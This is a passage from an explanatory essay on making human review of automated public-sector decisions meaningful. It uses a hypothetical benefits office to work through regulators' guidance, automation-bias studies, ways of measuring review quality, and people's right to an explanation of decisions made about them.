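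*Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an annex to the authority's August letter to the Dutch tax administration, restates the core of the final version. Reviewers must have access to all the relevant data, be competent to decide, and be able to overrule the algorithm, and they must do so when necessary. If time pressure or an unclear system hinders them, the decision may still count as solely automated, which has legal consequences.

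At least one change from the draft concerns training. The draft expected reviewers to understand in general how an algorithm reaches its results. Several respondents asked the authority to address AI literacy, according to the summary of responses, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists AI literacy among the final requirements. Respondents also wanted to know what counts as a "decision" and when it "significantly affects" someone. The authority acknowledged in its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that the final version leaves both questions open.

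The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, adds specific controls. The EDPS wrote it to help EU institutions assess their own arrangements and states that it is not a formal compliance test.

### What the reviewer knows

If the official sees only the income and the number of missing documents, they can only repeat the software's addition. The Dutch authority's August annex concludes that a review may not be meaningful enough if the reviewer can't obtain all the relevant data or consider individual circumstances. The March draft gives examples of facts that a person can interpret and an algorithm may misread. A huge amount that looks like fraud may be due to a misplaced comma, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected.

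But more information isn't always better. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns in the draft that additional facts can increase the influence of a reviewer's prejudices, and that applicants may find further questions burdensome. The EDPS checklist recommends hiding sensitive data that the review doesn't strictly need. In the benefits office, officials should be able to see everything the applicant sent, search the post and phone the applicant. They don't need medical records unless the applicant says illness is part of the hardship.

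Reviewers also need to know the subject and the system. Under the UK ICO's *Human review* guidance, they should have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence. Where nobody can master both the subject and the software, the Dutch draft suggests a "team in the loop", in which caseworkers decide about people and colleagues with technical expertise evaluate the algorithm. A hospital might need such a team, but the benefits office doesn't, because anyone can learn its formula in a minute. Its training should focus on how the formula fails. The EDPS checklist recommends exercises based on known failures, which here could include files with lost documents.

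### Judging before or after seeing the score

People tend to hold on to the first piece of information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. An official who first reads "63: refuse" may search the file for reasons to refuse. The Dutch draft therefore suggests having reviewers sometimes decide before the algorithm gives its output, which is called cognitive forcing. The EDPS mentions in its 2025 report that some radiologists already work this way.

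Having reviewers judge a case before they see the model's output takes longer, and it is impractical when a decision is urgent. It also makes little sense if the model has found something the reviewer can't, such as a pattern across thousands of scans. The reviewer then needs the output to know where to look, although they can still record a first impression beforehand.

The benefits office has no such reason to show the score first. The formula uses two facts already in the file, so the official learns nothing new from the 63 about whether the applicant is entitled to the money. The official should decide from the file and record that decision before the score appears. If the score and the decision disagree, the official can look again, and the office can count how often officials change their minds.

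Even when the score is hidden, officials can infer why a file reached them. The Dutch draft proposes adding random cases that the algorithm didn't select. If the office added 100 applications that the model would approve, they would make up 9% of the 1,100 files and take another 33 hours to review at 20 minutes each. That might keep officials alert, but they would still be right to assume that the model would refuse nearly every application they saw. An even mixture would require adding 1,000 files, which would take 333 hours to review.

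Screen design also matters. A red risk score can suggest guilt, and if the software sorts people alphabetically by town, someone in Amsterdam may be more likely to face an investigation than someone in Zoetermeer. The draft's most serious example is the USS Vincennes, the warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its crew had to work out part of the aircraft's movement in their heads or on scrap paper because their screens didn't display it.

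The draft also suggests varying how results appear so that reviewers don't fall into a routine, but acknowledges that a different presentation can change the decision. This is a strong objection in the case of a public benefit, because two applicants with identical claims might get different answers. Varying the order of the files is safer than varying how the office describes the people in them.

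### The time budget

Suppose an official takes 20 minutes on average to read a file, search the post, phone the applicant and write down reasons. Reviewing the 1,000 recommended refusals would then take about 333 hours a year, compared with 25 hours at 90 seconds each. The 333 hours are roughly a fifth of a full-time official's year, assuming 1,600 working hours.

The Dutch draft says the ideal amount of time per decision depends on the context, so the manager should treat 20 minutes as an average for planning and not as a limit. If 700 simple files take 10 minutes each, the same 333 hours leave about 43 minutes for each of the other 300. Spending exactly 20 minutes on every file would waste time on easy files and cut short the phone calls that might reveal a mistake.

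The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. At 20 minutes per file, an official who reviews for six hours a day could handle 18 files a day, so the year's refusals would take about 56 working days. A maximum workload matters because managers more often set a minimum. According to the EDPS, performance targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme prioritised the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

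### All cases or only uncertain ones

The office could save time by sending officials only the cases in which the model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose again that half of the 200 wrongful refusals are among the 250 files that score just over the threshold.

| Files reviewed | Hours at 20 minutes each | Wrongful refusals among them | Hours per wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 close to the threshold | 83 | 100 | 0.8 |
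| The other 750 | 250 | 100 | 2.5 |

If time is short, the 250 close cases should come first. But skipping the other 750 would leave 100 entitled people without their money to save 250 hours of work. Even if officials found only half of those mistakes, each correction would take five hours of review. That seems reasonable for a hardship payment, so this office should review all 1,000 cases.

An agency with a million applications might have to choose which cases a person reviews. A score far above the threshold is a poor sign that the model is right, because an applicant whose entire file went missing would also get a high score. The EDPS report recommends that a welfare system hand a case to a person when, for example, income records conflict with what the applicant declared, or when someone reports a hardship that they can't document. It adds that designers have to build in this handover,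 because a system that detects high uncertainty won't necessarily pass the case on. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining refusals can show which cases the handover rules missed.

The office also has to decide what the official receives from the software. The Dutch draft contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that gives a person the facts to draw their own conclusion. Some respondents to the consultation said reviewers should never receive a finished decision. The benefits software could follow their advice by sending "income 1,200 euros, no scan of the tenancy agreement found" without the word "refuse".

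### Authority to disagree

A person can take part in a decision process and still have no power over the result. When Ofqual standardised exam grades in 2020, for example, its external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so more time or better explanations would not have enabled the group to correct any grades. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but, according to the EDPS, met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

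Officers at Durham Constabulary could overrule the risk tool the force introduced in 2017, but observers found that its scores guided decisions about whether to charge suspects or release them onto the Checkpoint rehabilitation programme. Even if officers often agreed with the tool, they may still have used their own judgement, since it may often have been right. But where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions and to set up oversight accordingly.

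Reviewers may also be afraid to use the authority they formally have. Advisers at the Polish employment service could correct the category that an algorithm gave to a job seeker. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that their handbook stated that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

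The EDPS checklist requires organisations to record and analyse all overrides, and these records are necessary for finding faults in the system. But if an override requires a written justification and an acceptance takes one click, officials have a reason to accept. The benefits office should ask for a short reason in both cases. Managers should use the records to look for patterns and should not set targets for more or fewer overrides. Officials still have to answer for careless work, but a reasonable disagreement with the system should not count against them if it turns out to be wrong.

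The checklist also calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets a reviewer who suspects a general fault halt the entire system without risking reprisals. Suppose an official finds ten tenancy agreements in the wrong folder in one week. Overriding those ten refusals helps ten people, but the scanner may have misfiled many more agreements.

The office could let any official stop the system alone or require a manager's agreement. Requiring agreement prevents false alarms, but it takes time, and the manager may miss their own targets if the system stops. In this office, any official should be able to stop the refusals alone while payments continue. A false alarm would then delay some refusal letters by a day or two, and nobody entitled to money would lose anything.

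### A second reviewer

For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the checklist recommends that more than one person review the case independently, with a documented way to resolve disagreements. The second reviewer can work in parallel, without knowing the first reviewer's decision, or check that decision afterwards. The EDPS sees parallel review as better protection against bias from the first judgment, and sequential review as suitable when there is time for deliberate checking.

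The rule for resolving disagreements matters as much as having a second reviewer. Suppose each official independently recognises half of the 200 wrongful refusals and mistakenly approves 10% of the 800 applicants who don't qualify.

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals corrected | Wrongful payments | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 100 | 80 | 333 |
| Two officials, and the office pays if either finds the applicant entitled | 150 | 152 | 667 |
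| Two officials, and a third settles disagreements | 100 | 22 | 748 |

Adding a tie-breaker more than doubles the work without helping any more entitled applicants. It would help them only if each official recognised more than half of the wrongful refusals. It does sharply reduce wrongful payments, so it suits an office that mainly wants to avoid them. An office that cares most about people in need should pay when either official finds the applicant entitled, and accept that it will sometimes pay people who don't qualify.

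This office can save about 60 hours by giving the second official only the files that the first would refuse, without showing the first decision. The calculation assumes that the two officials make different mistakes, but if neither can search the post, both will miss the same lost documents.

### Keeping reviewers alert and motivated

The checklist recommends rotating reviewers across tasks so they don't become habituated, and periodically testing their decisions without the system's support. Rotation can waste experience, since someone who has reviewed housing documents for years may recognise a landlord who never issues receipts. The benefits office could keep that experience by having the same officials alternate between refusals, appeals and new applications during the week. People who hear appeals also learn what the first review tends to miss. Some organisations plant artificial errors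 to keep reviewers attentive, which also tests them.

Attention and skill don't help if the reviewer has the wrong aim. The EDPS, drawing on Sterz and colleagues (2024), says reviewers need "fitting intentions", meaning that they want to prevent harm to the people affected. Pressure from the organisation can weaken those intentions. In experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A benefits manager who praises officials for keeping spending down should therefore expect fewer corrections, even if every official can override the system.

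### When the reviewer is there to take the blame

Some organisations may involve a human mainly so that they can say a human decided. One witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people often rubber-stamp automated decisions after looking at them for three to five seconds, and that the purpose is to evade legal rules (openparliament.ca). *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government technology office, LOTI, and the law firm Shoosmiths, also says that review must be more than a token gesture.

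An organisation's own report of human review is weak evidence that the reviewers influence its decisions. The Dutch tax administration reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the 100 or more tools it uses to select cases for checking, and none for almost 15%. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens replied that the administration still had to assess whether the reported intervention was meaningful.

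An organisation's response to a mistake often shows what role the reviewer plays. The EDPS compares reviewers with pilots, whose "error" may result from poor training, bad procedures or a confusing cockpit. Its checklist calls for a root-cause analysis after a failure. If the benefits office wrongly refuses someone, the manager should ask why the document was in the wrong folder, whether the official could have found it and how many other files have the same fault. If the manager only asks who signed the letter, the official is there to take the blame, and the same fault will cause another wrongful refusal.

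In the Dutch consultation, respondents warned that reviewers can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. They also described "policy washing", in which an organisation builds a political decision into technology and nobody later takes responsibility for it. The 15 points could easily become an example of this. One respondent recommended that larger organisations name a senior person responsible for the whole process, and that managers receive training as well as reviewers. For the benefits office, that person is the head of service. The head of service also needs a contract that lets them demand changes from the supplier, because otherwise they would be responsible for a formula they can't correct.

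The head of service should involve officials in designing the process, since they know which facts the formula leaves out, and should update their training whenever the formula changes. The checklist gives 10% as an example of how many decision records to audit, and recommends including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Auditing 10% of the 10,000 decisions would mean reviewing 1,000 files. At 20 minutes each, this would take as long as reviewing every refusal. A smaller sample with a larger share of refusals would take less time and focus on the decisions that can leave people without money.

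### When the system needs too much correction

Alongside its checklist, the EDPS warns that a system is poorly designed if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and that the organisation should not put it into production until it has properly reduced the risks. The EDPS's 2025 report gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

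The checklist doesn't define "frequent". For the benefits office, the relevant figure is the error rate among recommended refusals, not among all applications, because officials review the refusals. Good officials would have to override the software about 200 times a year, and the office would be relying on them to correct errors caused by a rule it could change.

When software approves simple applications and passes the rest to a person, as the health insurer's does, each handover is planned and does not correct a failure. Until the council has reconsidered the 15 points, the office should therefore use the score only to select the 1,000 files that need an official, not to recommend refusals. Reviewing those files would still take 333 hours.

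## Testing whether human review changes decisions for the better

Officials with 20 minutes for each file and the authority to override the model might correct most of its mistakes, or they might add as many as they remove. The EDPS counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, so their office has to compare its decisions with those it would have made without review.

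Reviewers can over-rely on a system by accepting its wrong recommendations, or under-rely on it by rejecting its right ones. An experiment that measures only one of these errors can make the same reviewers look much too trusting or much too suspicious, depending on which error it measures.

### Overriding the wrong cases

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured how often people reject correct and incorrect AI advice. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. An AI system gave advice on each listing, and the researchers selected the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their overrides introduced more than twice as many mistakes as they removed.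 Their accuracy was between 62% and 67%, depending on what the screen showed, compared with the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the advice.

The study excluded professional car dealers, who might have done better. But the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had already found a similar pattern among professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose one from each pair to hire or lend to, and earned more if the chosen person had performed well.

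About a third of the professionals worked alone. The others saw grades from either a generic AI system, which used gender and nationality, or a "fair" one, which did not. Even when a system graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. In the lending task, the applicants they chose repaid an average of 109 points without AI and 110 with the generic system. The applicants the generic system graded higher repaid 120. That last figure may overstate the system's performance because the researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants, as they acknowledge in the conference version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

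In this experiment, human oversight did not prevent discrimination. Participants followed the generic system, which favoured men and Germans, as readily as the fair one. On their own, participants tended to favour women and Germans. The fair system removed the difference between men and women, but German participants still chose fewer Italians. Participants who used the generic system chose fewer Italians, and the men among them began to favour male applicants.

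Gaudeul and colleagues describe the participants as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards automation. But participants who ignored much of the advice still absorbed some of its bias, so a low rate of agreement with a system doesn't prove that reviewers are independent of it.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. The losses occurred mainly where the AI alone was better than the person, while the combination tended to outperform both where the person was better. Comparing against the better of the two is a demanding test, because a combination can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

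The hiring and lending professionals in these experiments had the same facts about each applicant as the AI, so they had little to add except their own preferences. A benefits official who can phone the applicant and search the post can find facts that the formula doesn't include. The experiments are therefore better evidence about an office that allows 90 seconds per case than about one that gives officials time to investigate.

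### Missing the system's mistakes

Some of the clearest evidence of over-reliance comes from radiology. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in July 2026 in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at those images slightly less.

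But when the tool flagged healthy tissue by mistake, readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of these cases, compared with 21% when they read alone. They could dismiss false alarms, but they were reassured when the tool flagged nothing. The benefits office could have the same problem if its screen highlights a missing document. The official may investigate the missing document thoroughly and never notice an extra zero in the applicant's income.

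In office work, too, how often people catch a mistake depends on its type. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

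People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors but also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. Participants made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure for anything they marked as wrong. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy did not fall. A benefits office that demands written reasons only for overrides should expect both effects.

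The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. It also cites research showing that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three suggestions either all correct or all incorrect, and found no meaningful effect on the next seven.

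Experience gives reviewers some protection against AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a study in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans, and the AI sometimes reported an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI.

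The best-known experiment found that even experts were vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
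|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. The table also compares results after right and wrong suggestions, rather than results with and without AI, so part of the gap may come from good suggestions helping the radiologists. The 2026 mammography study avoids this problem because it first measured the same readers without AI.

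### When explanations help

The experiments give only limited support for the idea that seeing the reasons behind a recommendation helps an official recognise a bad one. When Mishra and colleagues added a written explanation to the advice about cars, the odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%. Participants followed correct advice in 74.6% of cases, up from 69.9% without an explanation. They rejected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases, down from 40.0%, but this second difference could easily be due to chance.

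The explanations made people agree with the system more often, and agreeing was usually correct because the system was usually right. If the advice had been right only a quarter of the time, the same behaviour would have slightly reduced people's accuracy. An earlier meta-analysis, which Mishra and colleagues cite, found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further.

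Another kind of detail increased over-reliance. Some participants saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, as well as the overall advice. They rejected wrong advice in 35.8% of cases, compared with 41.9% for those who saw only the overall advice. Participants took agreement between the two assessments as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. An official could make the same mistake when they see that both the income and the missing document "support" a refusal.

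Explanations have sometimes made little difference to specialists' decisions. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave 92 radiologists across two studies AI suggestions with no explanatory information, some, or a lot. The radiologists tended to follow both right and wrong suggestions, however much explanation they received.

Explanations have reduced over-reliance when they made the answer easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a cost-benefit account in which people rely less on an AI when checking its recommendation takes less effort than doing the task themselves. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments, in which 731 participants tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In difficult mazes, highlighting the suggested route reduced over-reliance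 because participants could follow it and see whether it ran through a wall.

Naming the missing document should help in the same way, because the official can look for it in a few minutes. Even a faithful explanation may be of little help to a busy reviewer who has no practical way to test it.

### Making reviewers think first

An office can also withhold the recommendation, as the benefits office does when officials record their own decision before seeing the score. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared several such arrangements in an experiment with 290 people. Participants decided whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation, while others could only explore the evidence and its uncertainties.

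Overall accuracy was similar in all the groups, but participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Adding an explanation to the recommendation did not prevent this. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people without AI. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but they also needed less evidence when they saw a recommendation.

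A similar shift in the benefits office could do harm without changing the total number of errors. If a recommendation leads officials to refuse claims on less evidence, more entitled people go without money and fewer ineligible people receive it.

Participants who explored the evidence averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. The extra time would probably matter less in the benefits office, where officials spend most of their 20 minutes searching and phoning.

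Forcing people to think can also annoy them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three ways of doing this with two ordinary kinds of explanation, using 199 participants. One way was to make people give their own answer before they saw the AI's. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but participants liked the most effective ones least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. According to *Who Does What?*, some studies suggest that forcing can worsen automation bias, and doctors who receive too many alerts may tire of them.

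The benefits office should therefore ask for one independent decision per file, because this requires little extra work there, and avoid adding repeated warnings and confirmation boxes. It should also check whether officials form a view first, since an official could type "refuse" in every file to reach the next screen without thinking about the case.

### The case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and argued that they require oversight that earlier research suggests people cannot reliably provide. It also argued that the promise of oversight makes governments more comfortable adopting flawed systems and shifts responsibility onto the staff who use them. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight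 works. The public should be able to examine that evidence before the agency adopts the system.

Experiments with puzzles and used cars cannot show that trained officials with access to the files will fail. That uncertainty supports Green's proposal, because an office that wants to rely on its officials is best placed to test them.

Better predictions may not be enough to improve decisions either. Green and Chen (2020) had 2,140 members of the public simulate two kinds of government decision, one of them about loans. Seeing a risk score changed how heavily participants weighed risk against other considerations. In the loan setting, they became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid. The benefits office's score measures only reasons to refuse, so its officials might give more weight to wrongful payments and less to hardship.

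### Counting what the officials change

Suppose two teams of officials each review the same 1,000 files that the model would refuse, of which 200 belong to people entitled to the money. A decision to pay counts as an override, whether or not the official saw the model's score. The first team overrides 20 refusals, 15 of them correctly, and the second overrides 250, 140 of them correctly. For comparison, a third team overrides 20% of the files at random.

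| Review | Overrides | Wrongful refusals left | Wrongful payments added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Team one | 20 | 185 | 5 | 190 |
| Team two | 250 | 60 | 110 | 170 |
| Random 20% | 200 | 160 | 160 | 320 |

The override rate alone is a poor measure of the quality of the review. The random team overrides one recommended refusal in five, which matches the share that are wrong, yet it leaves more errors than no review at all. The share of overrides that are right can also mislead. It is 75% for team one and 56% for team two, yet team one leaves 185 entitled people without money.

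Total errors are a better measure, but they treat a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad. The office can instead give each wrongful refusal a weight, w, which says how many wrongful payments would be as bad:

harm = w × wrongful refusals + wrongful payments

With w = 5, the harm is 1,000 without review, 930 with team one and 410 with team two. Team two causes less harm than team one whenever w is above 0.84, so someone would prefer team one only if they thought a wrongful payment was the worse mistake.

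If the weight w is above 4, even random overrides do less harm than accepting every recommendation, because more people get paid. Paying all 1,000 applicants would also do less harm than accepting every recommendation. If w is above 11.5, paying everyone does less harm than using team two, so the office would have no reason to refuse anyone on the basis of these reviews. The council should set the weight before anyone sees the results, because a manager who chooses it afterwards can make almost any team look good.

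### Separating judgement from readiness to override

Team two could have caught more mistakes because its officials are better at recognising them, or only because they override more readily. Signal detection theory, which Benk and Miller used for their word puzzles, separates the two explanations. Let H be the share of wrongful refusals that a team overrides and F the share of correct refusals that it overrides. Then:

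d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and higher proportions become positive numbers. The measure d′ is how well the team distinguishes wrong recommendations from right ones, and it is 0 for a team that guesses. The measure c is how much evidence the team needs before it overrides a recommendation.

| Team | H | F | d′ | c |
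|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team one | 7.5% | 0.6% | 1.06 | 1.97 |
| Team two | 70% | 13.8% | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Random 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.84 |

Team two is better at telling the cases apart and also overrides more readily. If the manager told team one to override as readily as team two, the bell-curve model predicts that team one would correct about 119 wrongful refusals but add about 167 wrongful payments. That would leave nearly 250 errors, more than if nobody had reviewed the files. Team one first needs better information or training, which a target for more overrides would not provide.

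### Finding out which decisions were right

These calculations assume that the office knows which 200 refusals are wrong. To find out, it needs to give a sample of files to caseworkers who haven't seen the score or the first official's decision, and have them investigate each case from the beginning. They should phone applicants and search the post, because if they checked only the original screen, they would miss whatever it left out.

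The sample must include cases that officials paid and cases they refused. Team two upheld 750 refusals, of which 60 were wrong. If the caseworkers investigated 150 of the 750 at random, they would find about 12 mistakes, which suggests about 60 in all. Because of chance, the plausible range would be roughly 30 to 90. The investigation also shows whether the model's recommendation was right in each case, so the office can calculate what would have happened if no one had reviewed the cases, without sending out any unreviewed refusals.

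The office can test a change in the process by assigning files at random. Officials might see the score from the start in half the files and only after they have decided in the other half. Every applicant still gets a review, and a difference in errors between the two groups is unlikely to come from one group having easier cases.

Comparing decisions made with and without the recommendation also helps to identify automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of breast imaging, counted a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's deliberately wrong suggestion, but some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI. If officials uphold 40% of wrongful refusals when they see the recommendation and 30% when they don't, the recommendation accounts for about 10 of the 40 percentage points.

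Asking officials how much they rely on the score is a poor substitute for these tests. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relation between how much participants said they relied on the AI and how likely they were to follow it.

### Planting errors

A planted-error test is quicker than a full investigation. The office puts files with known answers into the normal queue and counts how many wrongful refusals the officials catch. It can write new cases or use old ones that investigators have settled, with the names changed. Officials should know that the office runs these tests but not which files are test files, and the software must stop any letter or payment that a test file would trigger.

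Suppose officials catch 35 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of:

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) = 0.70 ± 0.13

The true rate could therefore plausibly be from about 57% to 83%. If the planted errors resemble the real ones, officials catch between about 115 and 165 of the 200 wrongful refusals. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many planted errors. The formula also treats the 50 results as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if, for example, one exhausted official handled 20 of the files.

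The test is much too imprecise to rank individuals. An official who catches 7 out of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from roughly 40% to 90%. A manager who used such results for appraisals would mostly reward luck and would encourage officials to spend their time looking for test files.

An average can also hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose 25 of the planted files have a document in the wrong folder, and officials catch 24 of them. In the other 25, the applicant fled a violent partner and doesn't need the document, and officials catch 11. The total is still 35, but the office has a serious problem with the second group. This pattern is plausible because Beck and colleagues' participants were much worse at catching errors that required knowledge of the rules.

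The office must plant correct refusals too, because a team that overrides everything would catch all 50 errors. Adding 200 correct refusals would keep the proportion of errors at one in five, as in the real files. The 250 test files would take about 83 hours to review. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that readers may unconsciously change their threshold when their list contains more cancers than usual, so the proportion of errors should be realistic. In an office with only 10 real errors in 1,000 files, 50 planted errors alone would make errors almost six times as common, and officials might become more alert than they are in an ordinary week.

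Planted errors only cover problems that somebody has thought of. The office still needs to investigate some real files at random to find others, such as a software update that has started recording weekly incomes as monthly ones.

### When people are owed a review for its own sake

Some people believe, as Susienka does about some grave decisions, that people are owed a human judgment. They may object that these tests measure the wrong thing. A court doesn't cancel a trial because a statistical model can predict the verdict. Similarly, the benefits office might owe applicants a hearing even if hearings didn't reduce its errors.

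The objection is right that accuracy can't be the only reason for review. In this office, officials review only recommended refusals, so an override never leaves the applicant with less money than the recommendation would have. Taxpayers, and perhaps other people in need, bear the cost of wrongful payments. An applicant can therefore reasonably want a review even if it makes the office's decisions less accurate overall. The case for such a review is weaker in hiring, where a mistaken override can deny another candidate the job.

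But a hearing does little for applicants unless what they say can change the result. The office can test this with pairs of files that are identical except for one relevant fact. In one file, the applicant explains that a flood destroyed the tenancy agreement, and in the other, the applicant gives no explanation. If officials treat both files the same way in 45 of 50 pairs, the applicants' reasons have little effect.

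Even when the office doesn't know who was entitled to the money, it can also check whether officials opened the documents an applicant sent, phoned when something was unclear, and answered the applicant's main point in the written reasons.

The two justifications lead to different responses when a review performs badly. If the office introduced review only to reduce errors and its officials do no better than the random team, it should stop the review or replace it with something that works. If the office owes applicants a human hearing, it can't abolish the hearing just because its officials do it badly. The office has to train them, give them more time or find other people.

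## Explaining a decision to the person affected and letting them contest it

A hearing doesn't help applicants much if they don't know why the office refused them. How much the office should explain depends on why it owes them an explanation.

### Why people may be owed an explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases this right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan their behaviour around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. People need to know the rules to do any of these things. The interest matters most where some people have authority over others who can't realistically avoid them, as in a welfare system.

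Vredenburgh argues that job applicants need the employer's reasons for thinking that a test matters, and not only evidence that something went wrong, because they cannot dispute those reasons without knowing them. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test that the employers used. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that fact alone. Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position would not have seen its significance.

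A right must also not impose too great a burden. Detailed personal explanations are expensive and hard to follow, while simple ones may be inaccurate. Vredenburgh therefore asks for a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, and for experts who help people use it free of charge. Where the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, the right rules out procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to comply. A hardship payment is an entitlement, so the office could not use a model that opaque to refuse people.

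The office has to tell the applicant with 63 points what it has recorded about them, as well as describe the rules. The applicant can't tell from the rule "Each missing document adds 15 points" that the office has counted their tenancy agreement as missing.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) bases the case for explanation on what the public needs to know, instead of what the applicant needs. Those who govern must achieve good results, follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise power, which in a democracy depends on authorisation by the citizens. Citizens can't tell whether officials meet these conditions if nobody can explain how the officials decide. Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. If one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you can't establish whether they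 have authority over you.

Lazar distinguishes this demand from a demand for justification. If the 15 points were sensible policy, the office could justify the figure. But citizens would still have a complaint if a contractor had chosen it without the council's approval, and they could learn this only if someone explained where the figure came from.

One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that trials can verify a treatment and that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors' aims. Neither condition necessarily holds when a government makes decisions about people. The benefits office could check its error rate by investigating cases, but an office under pressure to save money doesn't have the same aims as its applicants.

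Lazar's argument mainly supports explaining whole systems to reasonably competent citizens, so it is the better basis for the public record. The office could satisfy it by publishing the formula, its origin and its error rate, without sending any applicant an explanation. Vredenburgh's argument is the better basis for the letter to the applicant.

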